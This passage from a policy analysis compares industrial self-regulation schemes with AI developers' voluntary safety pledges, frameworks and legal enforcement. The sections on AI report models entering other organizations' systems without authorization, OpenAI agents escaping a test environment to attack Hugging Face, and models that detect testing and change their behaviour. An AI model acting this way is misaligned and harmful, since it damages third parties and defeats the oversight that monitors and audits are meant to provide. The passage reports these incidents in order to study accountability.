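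The programme seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. Estimates for the same years range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. The difference makes sense because an explosion wrecks the firm's own equipment and injures its own workers, so a firm may need only good advice to prevent one. Advice is less likely to reduce pollution, which mostly harms people outside the firm.

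### Adding an outside certifier

King and Lenox's study had some effect on the industry. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King recalls that chemical companies resisted the findings at first. They then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and created a system for disciplining members. King thought the changes had helped, and cited evidence that members had become more likely to use management systems that reduced toxic waste.

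Tests of the certification requirement, which became mandatory in 2005, have been less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. If the programme had started to work well, some effect should have appeared in at least one of these studies, though neither result proves that certification did nothing.

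A certifier can only check what the code requires. If the code requires a plan for reducing waste but no particular reduction, a firm can pass every inspection without reducing its waste. Certifiers may also have reasons to be lenient, because in most auditing markets the firms they inspect hire them.

### Who pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

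The researchers worked with the regulator and divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In one group, plants kept hiring their own auditors. In the other, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund also rewarded accuracy, paying 52,500 rupees an audit to the more accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

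Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new system. Gujarat's problem was therefore how auditors were hired and paid, not a shortage of honest ones. An audit firm could serve the same plant for three years in a row, so one that reported a violation in the first year might lose the next two years' fees, a total of 48,000 rupees. It might also lose other customers, since a plant with something to hide would look for a lenient auditor. Auditors don't risk these losses when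 someone other than the plant chooses and pays them.

Extra visits do little to raise p, the chance of detection in the compliance condition, if the visitor sees a breach but reports none. The appraisers who valued land for syndicated easements were in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. A plant could have bribed its assigned auditor if there had been no repeat readings, and lenient auditors would still have attracted the most business if they had not been assigned at random. The fall in pollution also depended on the regulator, which could close a plant or cut off its electricity. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, which would explain why the dirtiest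 plants responded most.

### Inspectors from other nuclear plants

American nuclear utilities have built a much more demanding system than Responsible Care. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Like the chemical association, it has a board of industry chief executives, and no law requires a utility to join. Yet every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, as Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

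The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described how it worked around 2010. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors and the rest were on loan from the industry, including peers who had to come from other utilities. Utilities paid for INPO according to how many reactors they owned. A utility therefore could not choose a gentler inspector, and INPO did not lose a customer when it gave a bad grade.

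INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. Anyone whose site had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Poor grades also cost money, because the insurer that the plants jointly own looked at INPO's ratings and charged the best sites lower premiums. No utility ever tried to leave INPO. One that left would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from another source, and might have lost its coverage.

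INPO can turn to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a last resort. It keeps its grades from the public but tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice passed its own assessment to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO has also acted against managers. In the mid-1980s its inspectors reported widespread safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where they learned that employees were sleeping on the job. After the plant shut down, INPO helped bring about the firing of the utility's leaders in 1988.

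INPO now concentrates on weaker plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, describes full peer reviews by 18 to 25 experts, with smaller visits in between. A smaller visit has a basic team of four, which grows if the plant is struggling. INPO follows each plant's data between visits and still grades plants from 1 to 5. Gallier's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) reports that just under 70 percent of stations are in the category that gets the least scrutiny, and that INPO hopes to reach 90 percent by 2030. This saves effort on good plants, but it relies on the data to show that a plant is getting worse before an inspector would have noticed.

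INPO's effect on safety is hard to prove. INPO reports in its section of the NRC's report that unplanned shutdowns have fallen markedly, but it is not a neutral judge of its own work. Every utility belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, and government oversight also became stricter after Three Mile Island. In one respect, INPO's task is easier than the chemical association's, because a utility that runs its reactors more safely often makes more money too. INPO executive Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

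New companies may not see it that way. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors in April 2026, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework. In July, Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reported that TerraPower had joined, but other advanced reactor companies can still stay out. A startup that stays out saves time and money, but an accident at its reactor could turn the public against every nuclear company.

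With few exceptions, an American firm that trades securities for the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by its members. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA under a statute, approves most of its rules before they take effect and hears appeals against its penalties. A broker that FINRA expels generally cannot go on dealing with the public, whereas a chemical company that left its trade association could still sell chemicals. FINRA is therefore closer to a regulator that the industry helps to run than to a voluntary pact.

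### Working in the shadow of the law

INPO and FINRA are each backed by a government agency. Many scholars think self-regulation works because firms expect the government to impose harsher limits if they don't restrain themselves. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, called the NRC its "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

The evidence fits this argument reasonably well. Gujarat's factories cut their pollution once accurate readings reached a regulator that could shut them down. Under Responsible Care, members' reports did not go to a regulator, and members did no better than other firms. A government can also impose penalties that competitors cannot agree on without legal risk. King and Lenox note that antitrust law limits how far a trade association can punish its members, and Brazil's soy traders faced a similar problem. But these are only a few cases, and they differ in many ways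 besides the law.

The threat of a law can also lead an industry to create a voluntary programme mainly to prevent that law. Suppose an industry faces a 40 percent chance of a law that would cost it $100 million. A voluntary programme that cut that chance to 10 percent would be worth $30 million to the industry, whether the programme reduced the harm or only reassured legislators. The industry therefore has every reason to choose the cheapest version that will reassure them.

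Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft cites research, based on the trade association's confidential documents, that concluded Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The Deepwater Horizon commission describes a clearer case. Electric utilities that had opposed rules on toxic coal ash offered a voluntary plan for managing it, and the federal environmental agency backed off, partly because of the plan. In 2008 a dam holding back coal ash in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons. Regulation might not have prevented the accident.

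The commission also criticizes a programme that the Securities and Exchange Commission started in 2004, under which the regulator left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The agency's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it four years later, after banks had misjudged their exposure to the housing market.

It therefore matters whether the law is only threatened or already in place. An industry can avert a threatened law by promising to behave well, and legislators may have turned to other issues by the time it breaks that promise. After utilities founded INPO, the NRC could still close a plant that INPO had failed to improve.

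Even so, a successful self-regulator can persuade the government to do less. In 2026 the NRC was planning to reduce its inspections of power plants. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended such plans by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's reviews were far more intrusive than the NRC's. That may well be true, but INPO's members cooperate partly because of what the NRC could do to them, so the NRC could weaken INPO by relying on it too much.

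### Private standards and private regulators

Recent proposals for governing artificial intelligence give private bodies a large role. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) favor voluntary standards developed jointly by companies, academics and civil society groups. They argue that standards bodies have more expertise than legislatures, can revise their rules faster and can work across borders. They concede that nobody has to follow the standards and that companies may capture the process, but they think good design can reduce these problems. They also argue that critics should compare standards with the regulation governments actually produce, not with an ideal.

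That is a fair demand, but the successes they draw on come largely from digital technology, such as the internet and mobile networks. A company that ignores the standard for a plug or a web page makes a product that does not work with anyone else's, so it will lose customers even without an inspector. But if it ignores a safety standard, its product may work just as well and reach the market sooner. Responsible Care's management codes were like safety standards in this respect.

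Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, object that private standards leave choices about values to bodies that voters cannot hold accountable. They propose that governments set the required results, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions at a bank. Private regulators, licensed by the government, would compete to find the best way to achieve those results, and each regulated company would have to hire one. When they wrote this, Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI and Clark with Anthropic, both companies that such a system would regulate.

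The proposal would avoid two of Responsible Care's weaknesses, because companies could not opt out and the government would demand results. But it would let a company choose and pay its regulator, as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors. Those auditors also needed a government license, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for filing false reports. They still filed them because the regulator rarely checked their work.

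Hadfield and Clark propose that governments judge private regulators by their results, which should work for frequent problems such as fraud. A bank handles enough transactions for an official to see within months whether its regulator is any good. But for a disaster that might happen once in thirty years, a careless regulator could have as clean a record as a careful one for decades. The government would have to check the regulators' work itself, much as the engineering colleges did with auditors in Gujarat, and would need some of the expertise that the proposal was meant to let it do without. Hadfield and Clark accept that their approach will not suit every case.

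### What the stronger schemes have in common

The schemes differ most in who does the checking and in what happens after a bad result:

| Scheme | Can a firm stay out? | Who checks | What a bad result can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Yes | The firm itself | Embarrassment |
| Responsible Care since 2005 | Yes | An outside certifier | Discipline by the association |
| Gujarat's old audits | No | An auditor the plant hires | Closure, if the auditor reports it |
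| Gujarat's reformed audits | No | An assigned auditor, with repeat readings | Closure |
| INPO | Yes, but existing utilities do not | INPO staff and rival utilities' experts | Higher premiums, dismissals, NRC action |
| FINRA | Rarely | FINRA, under federal supervision | Fines or loss of the business |

The stronger schemes use checkers whom the firm cannot replace, and a bad report leads to a loss that the firm cannot avoid by leaving the scheme. Compulsory membership is not enough, since Gujarat's old system had it and still produced false reports. Responsible Care's experience after 2005 shows that an outside checker is not enough either. Compulsory membership matters less if leaving would harm the firm enough. A utility is free to quit INPO, for example, but it would probably have to explain why to its insurer within days.

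Inspectors also need to measure what firms do. Gujarat's auditors measured pollution at the outlet, and INPO's teams watch operators deal with simulated emergencies. Responsible Care checked whether a firm had the right procedures, a test that is easier to arrange and easier to pass without changing anything else.

Whether firms comply also depends on how much a scheme requires of them. INPO mostly asks utilities to do things that also keep their reactors running, and its members are few and, as Rees noted, faced limited competition. A utility that spends an extra month on repairs does not usually lose customers to a plant in the next state. In an industry where such a delay would lose a firm its customers, the same inspections and grades would need much larger penalties behind them.

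## What have AI developers promised, and what have they kept?

AI developers work in an industry of that kind, since a company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. They have still made many safety promises since 2023. Governments brokered some, and others appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

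### Three pledges brokered by governments

In 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from leading developers. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behavior, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

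The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) sets no fixed end date for the pledges. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues, but nobody was responsible for checking compliance in the meantime.

The second pledge came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Signatories agreed to publish frameworks with risk thresholds set in advance. They also agreed to monitor whether their safeguards keep risks below those thresholds, assign staff and money to the work, and be "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). They pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below the thresholds. Each company chose its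 own thresholds, much as chemical firms chose their own targets under Responsible Care.

President Trump and six executives signed the third pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on September 29, 2026. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

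The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four undertakings. Each company will:

1. "implement robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
2. "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
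3. "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work;
4. designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of these people and see that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, and that the companies are committed to them either way.

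The accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", while the Speaker of the House called it a statement of principles. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

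The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) is more favorable. It welcomes the accord's flexibility, including the freedom to choose an auditor without a government license. But it asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust" and what would happen if a new developer ignored a standard it had never signed.

Gujarat's factories also chose their own auditors and got many false reports, so the freedom to choose an auditor looks more like a weakness. The fourth undertaking might help if the independent board committee hired the auditor without input from managers. The accord does not require this, and the company would still pay the auditor.

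The clause on hacking is more specific than the rest, probably because the signatories had just had incidents of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic had described four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. An outsider could tell that a company had failed to prevent such a break-in, but would need to see its controls to judge whether they had been "robust".

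### Scoring the 2023 pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers answered every question separately. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

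The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple lowest, with 4, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The first seven companies to sign also did much better than the next eight. The researchers suspect that the early signers' existing practices fit the pledges better. If so, their high scores are weak evidence of what the pledges achieved, just as an easement achieves little if the landowner would never have built.

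The scores depend on public evidence, and missing evidence can mean different things for different promises. Companies averaged 34 percent on third-party reporting, the promise to reward outsiders who find flaws, and eight scored zero. A reward only attracts people who know about it, so a company with no public sign of one probably had none.

Silence about the security of model weights is harder to interpret, since a company may have good reasons to keep the details secret. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The higher figure cannot be right, because the other five companies scored at most two points out of three, so the average is at most 20.8 percent.

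Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92 percent on labeling AI-generated audio and images, but half made no such models, and many of those got full marks by default. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they already had a commercial reason to do. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information about risks with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

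A few promises, such as "protecting children", were too vague for any evidence to show whether companies had kept them. Meta got the point for that promise because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, so their scores are generous on vague promises.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

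The main promise made at Seoul, to publish a framework, was easy to check. METR counted 12 of the 20 signatories that had done so. Two signatories, Z.ai of China and Mistral of France, still had no full published framework in mid-2026, judging by the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers twice a year. Both broke their promise and faced few consequences beyond a bad grade.

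Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the promises in the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the newness of the field does not fully explain the low scores.

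The table shows some of the available scores. The first column measures public evidence of action on the 2023 pledges. The second measures how firmly a company's framework commits it to good governance, such as audits and independent risk officers. The last column gives the Future of Life Institute's overall grade.

| Company | 2023 pledges | Governance promises | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
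| OpenAI | 83% | 35% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 49% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 12% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 25% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 21% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 15% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 23% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 7% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F |

Google's results differ widely across the measures. It published plenty of evidence that it acted on the 2023 pledges, but its framework commits it to very little oversight. None of the columns measures only whether companies kept their promises. The institute's grades cover 37 indicators, and only one is adherence to the Seoul pledge. Another is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, so a company can get a lower grade for disagreeing with a policy it never promised to support.

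The frameworks are weakest on the decisions that would require the greatest sacrifice from developers. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discuss pausing development. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify. The median score for planned safeguards against people losing control of an AI system was 6 percent.

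Outside checks are also limited. Anthropic's framework promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Some of the firmest promises came from companies further from the frontier. G42, an Emirati company, committed to annual external audits and was the only one with a formal risk committee of managers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies like this may face less pressure to keep their promises, which makes ambitious ones easier to publish.

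These scores rate only the companies' written frameworks. A company may be careful despite having a vague framework, or may ignore a detailed one. But if a company with a vague framework stops being careful, outsiders have nothing specific to hold it to.

### Promises that became softer

A framework has no separate holder, so the company that wrote it can rewrite it. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework. In the February version, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. In the August version, xAI removed the commitment to outside testing and wrote that it "may" notify law enforcement.

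Google DeepMind made similar changes. One of its thresholds had applied to models that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. The next version of the policy compared the pace only with "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three councils that oversaw decisions with an "appropriate governance function", and allowed the company to consider how much risk a model added beyond that of models competitors had already released.

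Neither company clearly explained its changes. Some may have been sensible corrections, and companies can improve their internal practice while simplifying a public document. But the revision removed some of the details an outsider would have needed to make the kind of comparison that an easement holder can make between a farm and its baseline report.

The provision about competitors makes companies' promises depend on one another. If one company lowers its safeguards, a rival that does the same appears to add less risk. The rival can therefore lower its safeguards without breaking its framework, and so can the next company. Meta's framework is similar because its threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a threat possible.

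### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of whether an AI developer will keep a costly promise. Anthropic presented it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low, so it would have to wait if they were not ready. In February 2026, version 3 of the policy removed the company's unilateral commitments to pause.

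The older promise was never as firm as that sentence suggests, because another clause covered competitors that went ahead without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk, and wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Version 3 widened this existing exception.

Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum's argument that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. The same reasoning supports dropping a unilateral pause. If one careful company stops for six months and its rivals do not, a company that may be less careful develops the dangerous capability at about the same time anyway, and an expensive pause has protected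 almost nobody.

With easements, it mattered whether a restriction's purpose had lapsed or the owner was only more tempted to break it. Both may be true of AI developers' promises. Suppose a three-month pause would have cost a developer $300 million when it made the promise and would cost $12 billion today. The cost of keeping the promise, C, would have risen fortyfold. The law imposed no clear penalty for breaking it, so only the damage to the company's reputation, R, deterred the company, and R is unlikely to have grown nearly as much. But rivals make a pause both more expensive and less useful, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

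The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors. Its reviewers said this "moving goalpost" had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which reported the findings, observed that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

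If a developer dropped its promise to pause only because pausing alone is useless, it should be willing to promise to pause when others do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing together, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But according to the Future of Life Institute, these offers apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stop at the same time on verifiable terms. The offers do not define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. Like the irrigators' pact with a very high threshold, such a pause might never begin, so a company gives up little by offering to join it.

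The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. The best argument for doing so is that nobody outside Anthropic had to agree to the change. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, and the company consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. A farmer who thought her easement had become pointless would have to persuade the land trust, and perhaps a court. Anthropic may have been right that a unilateral pause no longer served its purpose, but it was judging a restriction on itself, with billions of dollars at stake.

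### A restriction that cost a contract

Developers sometimes keep a restriction even when it becomes expensive. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. It kept those limits even though there was no holder to make it do so.

This is evidence that R can be large, or that a company's leaders sometimes care about a restriction for its own sake. It may have helped that the limits were narrow and easy to explain, and that employees and customers would have noticed if the company had given them up. People are much less likely to notice a slightly weaker threshold in a long policy document.

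The broader restrictions on military work did not last. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. All four now seek defense partnerships.

Anthropic also had trouble checking the limits it kept. After a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the company's system. He maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's limits, because a human had made the final decision. The limit concerns who decides, so he could say this without knowing the details, but the company could not tell whether its model had contributed to the deaths.

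### What outsiders can find out

Most of what outsiders know about AI companies comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public documents and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also surveys the companies. Five of the nine responded in 2026, but xAI, which had answered the previous survey, did not.

Governments also depend on the companies for information. OpenAI's framework scored only 10 percent on sharing information with governments and other companies, because it mentioned working with them but didn't specify what it would tell them. Anthropic's framework was firmer, and promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than a specified standard. If a company promised to report any break-in by a model within, say, 72 hours, a longer delay would clearly breach that promise.

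A company that reports its own incidents also has a lot of control over p, the chance of detection. A land trust can find a building's foundation by walking through the wood, whereas Anthropic itself reported the four break-ins by its models. If a company reports no incidents, outsiders may not be able to tell whether any occurred.

Even a reviewer with full access may not see how a model behaves when it isn't being tested. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behavior. Land trusts don't have this problem, because a monitor's visit doesn't change the condition of the land.

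Employees can fill some of these gaps if they are free to speak. OpenAI's framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but, in Stelling and colleagues' reading, did not commit the company to protecting people from retaliation. Anthropic and G42 made much firmer promises, and Anthropic explicitly promised to protect staff who report that it has not followed its own policy. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's written whistleblower policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

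Safety staff also need the power to act on what they know. The 2023 pledges and the Joint Commitment both include a promise to "empower" internal teams. In the study of the 2023 pledges, only Google and the developer Inflection earned the point for this promise, which the researchers called exceptionally broad and difficult to judge.

### Kept, broken or withdrawn

Few of the promises fit neatly into "kept" or "broken":

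| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do (2023) | Kept by all 16 companies |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws (2023) | No public evidence at eight of the 16 |
| Protect model weights (2023) | Impossible to judge from public evidence |
| Empower safety teams (2023 and 2026) | Too vague to judge |
| Share information about risks with governments (2023) | Shown by two of the 16 companies |
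| Publish a safety framework (2024) | Kept by 12 of 20 in METR's count |
| Pause unilaterally if risks become too high | Weakened or withdrawn by four leading developers |
| Refuse military work | Withdrawn by the same four |
| Limit surveillance and autonomous weapons (Anthropic) | Kept at the cost of a contract |
| Accept independent audits (2026) | Too early to judge |

Companies mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep or helped them sell their products. When a promise became hard to keep, they usually changed it rather than break it, with the Pentagon contract as the main exception. Counting only broken promises would therefore make the developers look more reliable than they have been. A land trust has to agree to an amendment before it is made, and it records amendments separately from violations. For AI developers, the only comparable record comes from outsiders who compare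 old and new versions of each document.

Vague wording also hurts developers that keep their pledges. One that has protected its model weights or empowered its safety team gets little credit, because outsiders can't distinguish it from one that has done neither. The 2023 study recommends that pledges specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies publish a report within six months. The Joint Commitment also requires reports, but they go to a committee of each company's own board.

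## Which AI developer commitments can anyone enforce in law?

A developer's published safety promise is usually not a contract, so breaking it does not by itself give anyone the right to sue. But a developer can break the law by misleading people about its safeguards, and some newer statutes require developers to follow safety policies they write themselves.

Much of the recent legal activity followed an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, but it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

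| Type of law | Who can act | Main remedies | Use so far over AI safety promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal deception law | Federal Trade Commission | Orders, then penalties for breaking them | Investigation |
| State consumer protection law | Mainly attorneys general | Orders, repayment, penalties | Lawsuits pending |
| State AI safety laws | Attorneys general | Penalties | No known penalty |
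| EU AI Act | European Commission | Fines, limits on sales | Requests for information |
| Contract | The parties | Damages, court orders | Dispute over OpenAI's agreement with California |
| Securities law | Federal regulator, investors | Damages, penalties | No known case |

### Misleading the public

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements or omissions were likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves.

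The FTC has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It put Facebook under an order in 2012, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, so a developer that misled people about its safety tests might at first get only an order to stop.

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later it sent legal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that these cover security incidents, safeguards and some marketing materials. The marketing materials matter because a deception case has to start from something the company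 told its customers. When the inquiry became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

Deception law does little to stop a developer from dropping a promise openly. Anthropic, for example, disclosed the change when it published a new policy without its unilateral commitment to pause. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because "we test every model for 30 days" is much easier to prove false than "we take safety seriously."

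The FTC, as enforcer, may also not want the promises kept. AI Central, an opinion newsletter, reports that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the leading developers' safety campaign as a strategy to lock out competitors. Someone with that view might gladly punish a developer for misleading its customers, but would have less reason to make it keep a promise to slow down.

States have similar laws, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under one of them on November 16, 2026. He alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies. He also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which he could prove without showing that the company broke a promise. The state argues that the testing's potential harm outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'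 Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

The suit asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court treated 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, the penalty would be

**80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000**

A court could count far more violations, for example by counting misled customers. Even so, OpenAI probably has more to fear from the state's other requests, for a court order to change its practices and for any profits it made from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the claims.

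### Laws that make developers follow their own policies

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turns some voluntary frameworks into legal duties. It applies most fully to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and carry out a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

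National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. Suppose a developer would earn $100 million by releasing a model a month before its framework allowed. Even if the state were certain to fine the developer, the maximum fine for one violation would take only 1 percent of the gain.

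Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. Employees can sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting serious risks. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, once an employee shows that a violation probably occurred, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct. This protection may matter more than the fines, because employees can see breaches that outsiders would never discover.

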